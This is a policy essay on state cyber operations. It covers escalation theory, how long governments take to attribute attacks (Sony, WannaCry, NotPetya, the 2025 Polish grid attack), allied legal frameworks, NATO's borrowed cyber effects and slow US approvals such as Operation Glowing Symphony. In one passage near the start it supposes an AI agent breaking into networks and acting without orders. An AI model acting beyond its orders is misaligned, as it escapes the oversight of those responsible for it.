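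Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argued in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019) that escalation has been rare because cyber weapons are badly suited to it. The right weapon may not exist when a leader wants to retaliate, its effects are uncertain and usually modest, and using it may sacrifice access that spies want to keep. Cyberattacks also seldom do enough damage to make bombing in response worthwhile. The two developed the case in a book, *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), which Borghard published under the name Erica Lonergan. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis are less confident. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), they accept that cyber operations can release pressure in calm times but argue that they could make a serious crisis worse.

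The Lonergans' explanation is convincing for the period it covers, but part of it depends on how slow and expensive cyber weapons have been to build. An AI agent that could find a way into a given network within hours would remove the first of their obstacles, and might weaken the third, since lost access would be easier to replace. None of these studies tested either effect.

### Which thresholds are settled

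The last column counts from March 1997, when the NSA received its permission. For an open question, it runs to December 2026.

| Question | Position | Date | Time since March 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the UN Charter apply to cyber operations? | Settled: yes | Koh's speech, September 2012, and a UN expert group in 2013 | 15 years 6 months |
| Is damage like a bomb's a use of force? | Settled: yes | Law of War Manual, June 2015 | 18 years 3 months |
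| Can a cyberattack trigger NATO's Article 5? | Settled that it can, not when | September 2014 | 17 years 6 months |
| Can smaller attacks add up to an armed attack? | NATO says they might | June 2021 | 24 years 3 months |
| Does severe harm without damage count? | Open | none | 29 years 9 months so far |
| Does any illegal force justify force in reply? | The US says yes, most others no | none | 29 years 9 months so far |
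| Is it illegal to enter another state's network? | Open, though spying alone is not generally forbidden | none | 29 years 9 months so far |

The bomb-damage rule is the best example of a settled rule for cyber operations. It has survived the changes of president in 2017, 2021 and 2025, and military lawyers were still citing the manual in December 2025. It is also the easiest case, and the 1999 lawyers had mostly solved it. They also noted that governments had not yet addressed whether breaking into another country's computers is a kind of trespass. Governments still disagree about that, although Cyber Command has been breaking into foreign computers continuously since 2018.

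## How long it takes to name an attacker

The victim of a cyber operation has to work out which state was responsible before it can take countermeasures. Announcing the answer can take much longer. In 2017 a worm called WannaCry locked computers in more than 150 countries. The NSA reportedly blamed North Korea within seven weeks (The Hill, 2017), but the White House took more than seven months to do so publicly.

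### Technical, political and legal attribution

*Attribution* (2021), a study by the German research institute SWP, divides the work of naming an attacker into three parts. In technical attribution, specialists use traces in the attacked computers to work out how the attackers operated and which known group they resemble. In political attribution, a government judges which state was responsible and decides whether to say so publicly. Legal attribution assigns blame under a particular law, either to a person who may face trial or to a state that has broken its obligations.

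In the technical part of attribution, investigators mostly compare the malware and the addresses of the servers it contacted with those from older cases. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025), about malware that hit Ukraine in 2022, gives examples. Code from Agent.BTZ, which attackers used against the US Defense Department in 2008, reappeared in a tool of the Turla group. The security firm Mandiant tied another group to the Chinese army partly through Chinese language markers in its code. Neither kind of clue is conclusive, since hackers reuse one another's code and can plant a false language setting. After an attack on the French broadcaster TV5 Monde in 2015, suspicion first fell on Islamic State, but investigators later traced the attack to hackers linked to Russia.

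Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes tracing an attack to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. An AI agent acting without orders would fit this scheme badly. Forensic evidence is best at finding the machine and seldom reveals who gave the order. When Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, blamed North Korea's leadership for WannaCry, a reporter remarked that an order from the top would not necessarily be visible in the code, and Bossert agreed (White House, *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack*, 2017). The Hill reported that the United States had separate intelligence pointing to a command from Kim Jong Un.

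The political step is unusually easy to see in Britain's attribution of NotPetya, destructive software that spread from Ukraine in June 2017. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. Ministers then considered that assessment alongside "the broader context" and judged that the Kremlin was responsible, according to the UK government's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*.

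Legal attribution usually needs stronger evidence than political attribution. Prosecutors have to use material they can show in court, which rules out much secret intelligence. European Union sanctions are a political response, but the people they target can challenge them before the European Court of Justice, so officials need a case that judges would accept.

### From evidence to a statement in Poland

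On 29 December 2025, hackers tried to destroy equipment and data at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers. The electricity and heating stayed on. In January Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that Russian intelligence services might have been involved but gave no hard evidence, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*.

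The security companies ESET and Dragos blamed the attack on Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, disagreed. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published on 30 January 2026, reported that the attackers' servers and routers overlapped heavily with those of a different group, known as Dragonfly or Berserk Bear. The FBI had already linked that group to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service.

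ESET had relied on the malware to identify the attackers, and CERT Polska on the infrastructure. ESET researcher Anton Cherepanov played down the dispute in SecurityWeek's *Poland Faced a Surge in Cyberattacks in 2025*: "Whether it's these Russians or those Russians is a detail." The difference probably is a detail for a diplomatic protest, but a sanctions list needs names, and a team that wants to disrupt the attackers' servers has to know whose they are.

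CERT Polska could not make a political attribution because it is authorised only to describe the attackers' methods and point to a likely group. Governments named Russia on 13 July, 196 days after the attack and 164 days after CERT Polska's report. The UK, jointly with EU member states, attributed the attack to Centre 16 in *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. Poland welcomed the EU and NATO statements in its *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026).

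The governments haven't explained what they did during those 164 days. They may have been checking the evidence, or waiting until they could all act together, since EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 members. The technical work wasn't finished by July. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published on 8 August, covers a second heat and power plant that the hackers had also attacked that December. Investigators found that the hackers had used a private mobile-data network, a route nobody had seen before.

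### Who decides, and what a statement costs

*Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) compares 164 public accusations by Australia, Germany, Japan and the United States. Foreign ministries and national cybersecurity, intelligence or police agencies made most of the announcements. Australia and Germany acknowledge having a formal decision process but keep its details classified.

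In 2016, about 19 years after the 1997 delegation to the NSA, President Obama put in writing a wider procedure for coordinating the US response to major cyber incidents. The Trump administration was still using it in December 2020, when agencies invoked it in their first statement on the SolarWinds hack, a break-in at federal agencies through a software supplier (statement reprinted on Lawfare by Marañon, 2020). The procedure is therefore a settled rule, but it covers coordination and sets no standard for how certain officials must be before they accuse anyone.

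A government that publicly accuses an attacker can lose its best source. Suppose an American team is reading a North Korean commander's messages and sees the order for an attack. Publishing the message would prove the case, but the commander would quickly change systems. The government can protect the source by announcing its conclusion and withholding the proof. When hackers wiped thousands of computers at Sony Pictures in 2014, the FBI named North Korea and offered three pieces of evidence: similar code, overlapping internet addresses, and a resemblance to a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation* explains that the FBI withheld the rest to protect "sensitive sources and methods".

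A government that names an attacker also risks retaliation, and it loses credibility if it accuses the wrong state. Rupp and Paulus add that naming a state can affect whether a victim's insurer pays. Bossert said the WannaCry delay was due to the danger of a mistake, and that it was more important "to do it right and not to do it fast".

Egloff and Smeets (2023), in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks*, treat the decision to name an attacker publicly as a series of trade-offs. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argued that attribution "is what states make of it". If they are right, better forensic tools will shorten the delay only when a government wants to name the attacker.

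### The delay in seven cases

The table counts the days from the attack, or from its discovery in the case of SolarWinds, to a Western government's public accusation.

| Case | Start | Official naming | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014, the US names North Korea | 25 |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 19 December 2017, the US names North Korea | 221 |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018, the UK and US name Russia | 233 |
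| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 | 5 January 2021, US agencies say "likely Russian" | 23 |
| Viasat, a satellite internet provider | 24 February 2022 | 10 May 2022, the EU, UK and US name Russia | 75 |
| Polish energy system | 29 December 2025 | 13 July 2026, the UK and EU states name Russia | 196 |
| Romanian government body | December 2025 | November 2026, Romania names Turla, a Russian-linked group | roughly 320 to 350 |

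The time it takes to name an attacker has not shrunk over the years. The two shortest intervals are from 2014 and 2020, and the longest is the most recent, which EconoTimes' *Romania Attributes 2025 Government Cyberattack to Russian-Linked Turla* (2026) reported on 16 November.

In the fast cases, the government had both good forensics and an urgent reason to speak. The hackers who attacked Sony were threatening cinemas over a film, and Sony had called the FBI within hours. In the SolarWinds case, President Trump had suggested that China might be to blame, and the agencies' statement contradicted him, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported. Their claim was also weaker than the others. CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2021) called the attackers "likely Russian in origin", and the White House did not formally name Russia's foreign intelligence service until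 15 April, 123 days after the discovery. The British had waited 233 days to accuse Russia over NotPetya, but by then they were almost certain.

Several of the figures change a lot depending on the dates used. British officials blamed North Korea for WannaCry in October 2017, which would cut that delay to between 142 and 172 days. Ukraine, the main victim of NotPetya, accused Russia on 1 July 2017, after four days. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that Washington followed London within hours, so the 233 days measure how long two allies took to agree in public. The SolarWinds hackers had been inside American networks since at least March 2020, so that delay was about ten months, rather than 23 days, if counted from the break-in.

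These seven attacks are weak evidence of any trend because they were hand-picked. Each was serious enough to make the news, and a government eventually named an attacker, so the set leaves out attacks that no government has attributed yet.

The *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research database, covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. According to EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, which follows attributions since 2022, most come within four months of the start of the incident. Some take 50 months or longer, but the average is falling. Four of the seven cases in the table took longer than four months, which fits EuRepoC's finding that official and legal attributions are slower than other kinds.

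The falling average may not mean that governments are getting faster. The tracker combines government statements with security companies' reports and hackers' claims of responsibility, so the average would fall if more hackers claimed their attacks, even if governments slowed down. The average also leaves out attacks that haven't been attributed yet, so a 2025 attack that takes four years to attribute won't count until 2029.

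### What became customary

Governments used to accuse one another of hacking mostly in private, if at all. The US Justice Department first made such an accusation publicly in May 2014, when it charged five Chinese military hackers with stealing secrets from American companies and a labour organisation. Seven months later, *Sony Hacking* (Levine, Thomas and Cloherty, 2014) still described the FBI's accusation over Sony as "a rare, official statement". By 2023, Rupp and Paulus had counted 109 attributions by the United States alone.

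Allies now often make these accusations together. Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan backed the American statement on WannaCry after seeing the analysis. In July 2026 the EU and Britain acted on the same day, and NATO also issued its *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026). The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reports that the United States also published a technical warning, co-signed by agencies from a dozen allied countries. EuRepoC finds joint attributions "exceptionally rare", but its count includes thousands of company reports. Rupp and Paulus looked only at government accusations and found that joint statements and advisories had become the main way the four countries they studied coordinated.

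Accusing an attacker jointly helps protect a state from retaliation and lets it rely on its partners' intelligence. It can also make the accusation look better supported than it is, because several governments may be relying on the same American analysis.

Indictments and sanctions have become routine too, though they often come much later than the first accusation. In September 2018, American prosecutors announced charges against a North Korean programmer for the Sony and WannaCry attacks, almost four years after the Sony attack. The EU created its cyber sanctions in 2019 and first used them in July 2020, more than three years after WannaCry and NotPetya. Only six of the 27 members publicly reaffirmed the sanctions against Russia, according to SWP. The delay between accusation and sanctions seems to have shrunk. Euronews' *Paris to summon Russia envoy over vast cyber campaign* (2026) reports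 that in July 2026 the EU announced sanctions on nine people and four entities on the day it condemned the Polish attack.

In 2015, about 18 years after the NSA's delegation, all UN members agreed on eleven voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace. Under norm (b), a state dealing with an incident should consider all the relevant information, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the consequences, but a government could do this and still accuse the wrong country. A 2021 UN expert report added to the list of things to consider and encouraged states to consult one another and set up national procedures. Rupp and Paulus conclude that neither text gives practical guidance.

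### No agreed standard of proof

The 2015 UN report also noted that accusations against states should be substantiated, but it didn't specify how or to whom. In speeches in 2016 and 2018, American and British government lawyers maintained that international law doesn't require a state to publish its evidence.

Governments have followed that view in practice. In October 2016 American agencies blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee and gave no evidence, according to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*. Rupp and Paulus found that governments mentioned evidence only occasionally and seldom stated how confident they were. Ten years after the 2016 accusation, Russia's embassy in Bucharest answered Romania by complaining that it had provided no proof. Russia would probably have denied the charge anyway, but without proof a neutral government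 had no way to judge who was right.

Eichensehr (2020) argues for a clear legal standard of evidence. Several companies and think tanks have proposed an international body to make attributions. Eichensehr would accept one only as an addition to the present system, in which many governments, companies and researchers each reach their own conclusions. Poland's case supports keeping that system, because ESET, Dragos and CERT Polska disagreed in public and outsiders could compare their reasons.

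A strict standard risks exposing intelligence sources. If governments had to publish enough evidence to convince a court, they would probably accuse less often, and the attackers best able to hide their tracks would benefit most. A looser rule might require a government to state its confidence and publish the technical evidence it can safely release. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* recommends something similar under the name "reasonable transparency". Neither kind of rule binds any government, 29 years and nine months after the NSA got permission to develop cyberattacks.

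### The silence over Stuxnet

Stuxnet came to light in June 2010. An Iranian general blamed the United States and Israel about ten months later, in April 2011, which would make this one of the slower cases by the table's method. The table leaves it out because no Western government joined the accusation. More than 16 years after Stuxnet came to light, no government has admitted responsibility for it.

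The silence set no legal norm, because a government that won't discuss an operation gives no opinion on its legality. But the silence was easy to copy, and the Kremlin also denies its operations. In practice, nobody expects a saboteur to admit responsibility, and the victim has to make the whole case for who did it.

At the WannaCry briefing, a reporter pointed out that the United States had reportedly acted against North Korea's nuclear facilities, though nobody would confirm it. Bossert replied that earlier administrations should have applied more pressure, and he didn't confirm it either. WannaCry spread through Windows flaws that the NSA is believed to have found and that were then stolen from it, though the agency hadn't confirmed this.

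Western governments also tend not to condemn sabotage itself when they accuse an attacker. Bossert called WannaCry "careless and reckless". British ministers objected to NotPetya's "indiscriminate design" and called the attack on Poland "reckless". Stuxnet, which checked its target several times before breaking anything and then broke only centrifuges, was arguably neither indiscriminate nor reckless. The wording may be accidental, but it allows a government to denounce these attacks without giving up the option of another Stuxnet.

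Other governments also publicly accuse the United States of hacking. China started making public attributions in 2020, as Rupp and Paulus note, and has since accused the NSA of breaking into a Chinese military research university. In June 2023 the FSB accused the NSA of breaking into thousands of Apple phones to spy on Russian diplomats. The United States can ask for proof, but it has helped establish that a state can accuse another without providing any.

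## How long US allies took

US allies had to settle the same questions about cyber operations, and most could watch the United States try first. Their pace varied considerably, which suggests that the technology itself did not cause the delay. Japan passed a law 16 months before its police and armed forces could start hacking attackers' servers. Britain had, by its own account, more than two decades of experience with cyber operations before it first explained in public how it runs them.

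For each of six allies, the table gives the date the government acknowledged an offensive capability, the date of the legal basis, and the date the government published a doctrine, meaning a general account of how its forces use the capability. The last column gives the lag from acknowledgement to legal basis. "Unknown" marks a date that the public record doesn't settle.

| Country | Capability acknowledged | Legal basis | Published doctrine | Lag to legal basis |
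|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | September 2013 | 1994, a general intelligence law | April 2023 | about −19 years |
| Canada | by August 2019 | August 2019 | unknown | none visible |
| Australia | April 2016 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Netherlands | June 2012, as a plan | the constitution, with no new statute | strategy June 2012, doctrine unknown | negative |
| France | by January 2019 | unknown | January 2019, in part | unknown |
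| Japan | October 2026 | May 2025 | unknown | −16 months |

### Old laws and new ones

Britain relied on laws it already had. In September 2013 the defence secretary, Philip Hammond, said the country was developing a military cyber capability that included "a strike capability", according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *New cyber reserve unit created* (2013). The National Cyber Force, which combines people from the armed forces, a defence laboratory, GCHQ and MI6, has run the operations since 2020. Its *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) traces the force's legal framework to three Acts on intelligence work and surveillance, from 1994, 2000 and 2016. Ministers approve the force's activities, and the foreign and defence secretaries are jointly accountable for them.

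Britain therefore had a way to authorise secret cyber operations before it could carry out many of them. By putting soldiers and spies in one force under the same warrants, it also avoided the argument that occupied American lawyers for years, over whether a secret military hack was a covert action. But Parliament is very unlikely to have had destructive worms in mind in 1994. The old Acts specify who can authorise an operation, but are much less specific about how much harm a minister may approve. The BBC's *UK's National Cyber Force comes out of the shadows* reports that ministers authorise the "more risky or novel operations", which suggests that officials can approve routine ones. Like the United States, Britain doesn't publish where it draws the line between the two.

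A 2001 statute opened the way for Canada's electronic spy agency to hack for intelligence, according to Lux Ex Umbra's blog post *CSE Act comes into force 1 August 2019* (2019). The agency was not authorised to attack foreign systems until almost 18 years later, under the Parliament of Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019). The Act separates "defensive" operations, which protect important Canadian systems, from "active" ones, which advance the country's interests abroad. The defence minister authorises both kinds, but an active operation also needs the foreign minister's request or consent. The agency may not kill or injure anyone, intentionally or through criminal negligence, or wilfully try to obstruct democracy. Chesney found no American law that flatly forbids particular cyber acts in this way.

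This statute settled who approves an attack, but Canada's agency had not yet explained how it applied the international rules on sovereignty and force. After the statute took effect, the country's intelligence watchdog concluded that the agency still needed to spell out how its operations comply with international law, CKOM reported.

The Dutch government sought legal advice on cyber operations three years before it set up a cyber command. In August 2011 its ministers sent 12 questions to two advisory bodies, one on foreign policy and one on international law. They first asked which military and political objectives would justify building a cyber capability. The answers came that December in the Advisory Council on International Affairs' *Cyber Warfare* (2011). A strategy followed in June 2012, and the defence minister set up the Defence Cyber Command in September 2014, according to its commander,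 Folmer (2014), in *The Defense Cyber Command, a new operational capability*. The highest-ranking Dutch officer controls the command's use. *Decision-making and parliamentary control for international military cyber operations* (Ducheine, Arnold and Pijpers, 2020) explains that the legal basis is the Dutch constitution, which gives the armed forces three purposes: defending the kingdom, promoting the international legal order and protecting other vital interests.

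The Dutch government did not set out its reading of international law until 2019, about seven years after the strategy, in a letter to parliament that covers sovereignty and the use of force (CCDCOE's *National position of the Netherlands (2019)* reproduces it). The letter still called for international debate on how the law applies.

Japan is the clearest case of a country that legislated before acting. Its parliament passed the active cyber defence law on 16 May 2025 (Science Japan, 2025), after a series of intrusions. These included a 2023 breach of the government's own cybersecurity centre, which the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* attributes to suspected Chinese hackers. The law lets police and the armed forces break into a server when they detect signs of an attack and delete the harmful programs on it. They got that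 power on 1 October 2026, six months after the government set up an independent committee to judge whether each action was appropriate, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026).

Japan calls breaking into attackers' servers to disable them defence. The purpose is defensive, but the technique is the same as in an attack, and a senior member of the administration compared the power to the ability to strike enemy bases (TV Asahi, *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置*, 2026). By the end of October the government was already announcing plans to disable attackers' computers after a rise in attacks (Ziegler, *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an*, 2026).

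### Announcing the weapon first

On 21 April 2016 Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull launched a cyber security strategy and said that Australia had "an offensive cyber capability", housed in its electronic spy agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (Computerworld's *Cyber deterrent*). The Parliament of Australia's *National security—cybersecurity*, a parliamentary library briefing, confirms that no government had acknowledged this before and notes that no further details were public. By mid-2017 the government had directed the capability at criminal gangs abroad and was also using it against Islamic State.

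The directorate works under a 2001 intelligence law, but it isn't clear when officials first interpreted that law as covering attacks. The table therefore has an "unknown" for Australia, although some legal basis presumably existed.

On 18 January 2019, France's armed forces minister, Florence Parly, presented what *France's New Offensive Cyber Doctrine* (Laudrain, 2019) calls the country's first doctrine for offensive cyber operations. The public saw only extracts, and the chief of the defence staff said the same day that the doctrine itself was secret (French Ministry of the Armed Forces, 2019). The extracts include a chapter on legal limits. The ministry set out its full view of international law that September, so France, unusually, explained both its offensive doctrine and its legal position within a year.

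### How NATO borrows cyberattacks

NATO doesn't attack networks as an organisation, but its members do, and they can provide the effects of their operations to the alliance. This arrangement is called Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies. Under *AJP-3.20*, NATO's cyber doctrine from January 2020, it covers any action, defensive or offensive, outside the networks that NATO owns or has permission to enter.

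Suppose a NATO commander, rather than an American one, wants a foreign army's fuel schedules frozen for 48 hours. The North Atlantic Council must have approved the commander's mission. The staff describe the effect they want, and NATO's Cyberspace Operations Centre helps fit it into the plan. The commander then has to wait for an ally to volunteer. If one does, its operators do the work under national command and law, and their government can set any limits it likes. The commander will learn that the tankers have stopped but may not learn how the ally stopped them.

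Under the doctrine, the Council can attach rules of engagement to the plan for a particular mission. The allies therefore don't have to agree on a permanent set, like the standing rules that the United States has for its own forces. Writing a permanent set would require allies to reveal a good deal to one another about their cyber tools, and a tool can become useless once enough people know how it works.

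They would also have to settle legal disputes. The Lieber Institute's *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions* (2020) describes several. Britain holds that sovereignty is not a rule that a cyber operation can break, and it entered a formal reservation to a footnote in the NATO doctrine that implied otherwise. France takes the strictest view, that any effect a foreign state causes on French territory by digital means breaches French sovereignty. Estonia thinks an ally may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf, but France disagrees.

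These differences would affect the fuel operation if the army rents its servers in a neutral country. A British team could treat the break-in as lawful so long as it did not amount to coercive intervention. A French team would need a legal justification for the same break-in, if France holds itself to the standard it applies to others. Both teams could comply with NATO's doctrine, which requires each ally to follow international law and its own national laws but leaves each to interpret the law of neutrality for itself.

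The doctrine's drafters left out other questions, such as whether destroying civilian data counts as an attack on a civilian object. Michael Schmitt, who wrote the institute's analysis, thought this wise, because any of them might have kept the members from agreeing. The omissions also help explain how quickly NATO moved. It declared cyberspace a domain of operations in July 2016 and had principles for lending in 2017, a procedure in 2018 and a doctrine three and a half years after the declaration.

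This causes problems for commanders later. Defense News' *Here are the problems offensive cyber poses for NATO* (2019) reported that David Bailey, a legal adviser to the US Army's cyber force, liked the idea of voluntary effects but warned that they "will not fall under the command and control" of the NATO commander. A commander who can't inspect the tool has to trust the lending state's estimate of the damage to bystanders, and according to the doctrine, such estimates are unusually hard to make in cyberspace. C2COE's *Not a Flaw, but by Design* (2026), from a NATO-affiliated centre that studies command, defends the arrangement as practical because states won't hand over these capabilities. That is probably right about the states, but it doesn't help a commander whose plan depends on a voluntary contribution.

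### Did latecomers copy?

Some US allies looked to others when developing their cyber doctrine. At a 2018 hearing of the French National Assembly, an official responsible for France's review of cyber defence described two trips to the United States and consultations with Britain, Germany, Australia, Japan and Singapore. The comparison showed that France was somewhat behind in putting its policy into writing. France published its doctrine within about a year of the hearing. Denmark borrowed more directly. Danish Defence's *JDMCO* presents its cyber doctrine as an interpretation of NATO's, adjusted to Danish conditions. Where the two differ, Danish forces follow the Danish text, even in a NATO operation.

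Copying seems to shorten the drafting, since a latecomer can take over definitions, planning steps and chains of approval, but it doesn't settle contentious questions. France consulted the British and then took the opposite position on sovereignty. Reuters' *NATO mulls 'offensive defence' with cyber warfare rules* (2017) reported that seven allies, including the United States, Britain and Germany, were drawing up shared principles on what justifies using cyber weapons. The NATO doctrine that followed still left the hardest legal questions to each member.

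Japan started last and could learn from every other country's experience, but it has not been especially quick. Its powers to collect and act on communications data start on 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). That is 30 months after parliament passed the law, and nearly 14 months after the police got permission to disable servers that such data would help them find. Japan's constitution guarantees the secrecy of communications, and Japan could not copy from another country a way to reconcile that guarantee with searching internet traffic. It used the time to set up its oversight committee before the first operation.

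The French and Danish cases are better evidence that copying existing rules helps a country write its own faster than that it shortens the lag between capability and rules. Measuring that lag requires knowing when each country's hackers were first able to carry out an attack, and neither government has published that.

### How far the public dates mislead

The British dates err on the late side. In 2013 Hammond described a strike capability as under development, but in 2023 the National Cyber Force wrote that it was building on experience of "over two decades", which included disrupting terrorists' communications and supporting troops in battle. It didn't date the operations, so the first attack may have come later. If the experience began with disruption, though, Britain had the capability by early 2003, and its published doctrine took at least 20 years to follow, instead of the nine and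 a half that the table implies.

The force's reported founding date also changed. Prime Minister Boris Johnson told Parliament in November 2020 that it was already operating, and ITPro's *UK gov finally unveils its new National Cyber Force* put the start in April of that year.

For the Netherlands, by contrast, counting from 2012 would overstate the lag, because the country did not yet have an offensive cyber weapon. Its 2012 strategy only announced an intention to develop one, and the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Defence Cyber Strategy* (2015), an update published that February, still listed developing offensive tools among its goals.

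The date a doctrine was published is also an unreliable end date, because the rules may already have existed in secret. Britain keeps most of its framework secret and generally doesn't acknowledge its operations, and France wrote a secret doctrine before drawing a public one from it. Statutes are more reliable because democracies normally have to publish them, so the Canadian and Japanese legal dates are the firmest in the table.

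The six countries are also not independent tests, because all of them work closely with the United States, several share intelligence with it, and at least France studied the others before writing its rules. The table leaves out any ally that has a capable force but has published nothing about it.

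## Why the rules came late

If the technology itself did not cause the delay, something in the way governments work must have. In the American case, the possible causes are secrecy, agencies that could block approval, fear of losing intelligence access, the comparison with nuclear weapons, unclear law, and too few operations to learn from. Unclear law certainly contributed, since the dispute over covert action restricted secret military operations in peacetime until 2018. The other causes are harder to separate because they often worked together.

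### Four agencies and one order

In 2008 NSA analysts found malicious software called Agent.btz on two classified networks used by the military and the intelligence agencies. It had also spread to other computers, some of them abroad, and the military's network-attack unit proposed ways to neutralise it on those computers. *Uncertain Rules of Engagement in Cyberspace* (Chesney, 2011) summarises a Washington Post account of the argument that followed. Senior officials refused because they thought Agent.btz was a spying tool and that spying didn't justify so aggressive a response. General Cartwright said of a commander's right of self-defence that "you don't know how far you can carry it".

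In 2009 officials tried to settle the matter with a standing order on malicious software that threatened private networks in the United States. One draft would have allowed the military to respond only to a hostile act that was about to cause death, serious injury or damage to national or economic security. Even this failed:

- The Justice Department feared a precedent for military action on domestic networks.
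- The CIA did not want the military on its foreign turf.
- The State Department worried that the military would accidentally disrupt a server in a friendly country.
- Homeland Security wanted to keep its leading role in protecting civilian networks.

The order that officials finally signed in February 2011 confined the military to defending its own networks, unless the president gave special permission to go further. This is probably the defensive order that Warner says Defense Secretary Gates endorsed in early 2011 and Cyber Command worked under until 2018.

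This is the best evidence that objecting agencies could delay a rule as well as an operation. The argument took more than two years, and the order sent the original question, what to do about hostile software on other people's computers, back to the president. Unclear law made the blocking easier, because no treaty or statute settled when spying software justified a response and each agency could rely on its own reading.

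The State Department's worry was reasonable. The Lexington Institute's *Warfare In Cyberspace Grows Increasingly Complicated* describes a website that the CIA and the Saudi government created to catch extremists. The Pentagon found that militants were also using it to pass information to al-Qaeda fighters in Iraq. In 2008 the military shut the site down despite its intelligence value, disrupting more than 300 other servers.

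The spies lost that argument. NSPD-38, a secret 2004 directive, had already set out how to settle disputes over whether to attack a network or keep watching it. Fear of losing access therefore better explains why individual operations were slow than why rules were missing.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American planners prepared a cyberattack to freeze billions of dollars in Saddam Hussein's bank accounts. "We had the tools," a senior official told The New York Times (Markoff and Shanker, 2009, *Halted '03 Iraq Plan Illustrates U.S. Fear of Cyberwar Risk*). Bush administration officials worried that the damage would spread through the world's financial system, perhaps to the United States, and the attack never went ahead.

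A cyberattack that might wreck the world's banks has something in common with a nuclear strike, but presidents also decided on much smaller cyber operations themselves. In May 2007 Bush authorised an NSA attack on the mobile phones and computers that Iraqi insurgents used to plan roadside bombings. According to Nextgov's *The cyberwar plan, not just a defensive game* (2009), he made the decision at a meeting in the Oval Office. In the same war, American officers could often order an air strike on bomb-makers without asking the White House.

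General Alexander recalled that when he took over the NSA in 2005, many people saw cyber operations as the equivalent of "either nuclear exchanges or commando raids". A president can approve either of those one at a time, but officials had not foreseen campaigns that would last for months and involve hundreds of small decisions.

So officials did have a rule, which was to ask the president. The nuclear comparison delayed the next rule, on when somebody else could decide. That comparison lasted a long time. Gary Corn, the former Cyber Command lawyer, told DefenseScoop in 2025 that ten years earlier many senior officials still talked about any operation outside the military's own networks in terms of nuclear conflict.

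### Operation Glowing Symphony

The best-documented case of slow approval is Operation Glowing Symphony, Cyber Command's 2016 attack on the Islamic State's propaganda. Martelle (2018), in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, compiled a timeline from military papers released under the Freedom of Information Act. On 5 May 2016, an order with no geographical limit created a task force to develop tools to damage or destroy the group's networks, computers and phones.

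The group ran its media operation carelessly. Its administrators put most of it through ten accounts and servers, according to WNYC's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS*, and the task force spent the spring and summer preparing to seize them. It planned to log in with the administrators' credentials, delete files such as battlefield videos, and change the passwords to lock the propagandists out.

The servers were in 35 countries, many of them American allies. Cyber Command had permission to support the war in Iraq and Syria, but for targets elsewhere it had to consult other agencies at length and get White House approval. Planners had to produce four documents for each mission: an estimate of the intelligence that the attack would gain or lose, a political and military assessment, a legal review and a concept of operations. They also had to clear each target with the intelligence agencies under a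 memorandum from the 2000s, evidently the May 2007 agreement that PPD-20 cites. *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* noted that the memorandum's wording reflected the policies and capabilities of that time.

U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, completed in December 2016, describes the plan's path through the approval process, although censors removed most of the dates. The planners sent the plan to the other agencies, briefed the State Department by video, and held a conference that eased some of the agencies' concerns. A targeting board confirmed that the Islamic State was a valid military target. The plan then went to the Justice Department.

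After all this, at least one agency still formally objected. The heads of Cyber Command and Strategic Command, its parent headquarters, tried to persuade the objectors and only partly succeeded. The dispute then went to Defense Secretary Ashton Carter, then to meetings of the departments' deputies, and finally to meetings of their heads. They adjusted the plan before Carter approved it.

The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies* describes one of the main disputes, which was over whether to tell allies about operations on their servers. The directors of the CIA, the FBI and national intelligence, along with Secretary of State John Kerry, thought that not telling them would damage relations. Carter, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of Cyber Command thought that telling them would cause leaks. The government eventually notified 15 countries and acted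 in about a third of them. Former officials told Volz (2020), in *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate*, that the argument over Germany was especially fierce. Another question was whether deleting the propaganda would disrupt allies' efforts to learn about the group from it.

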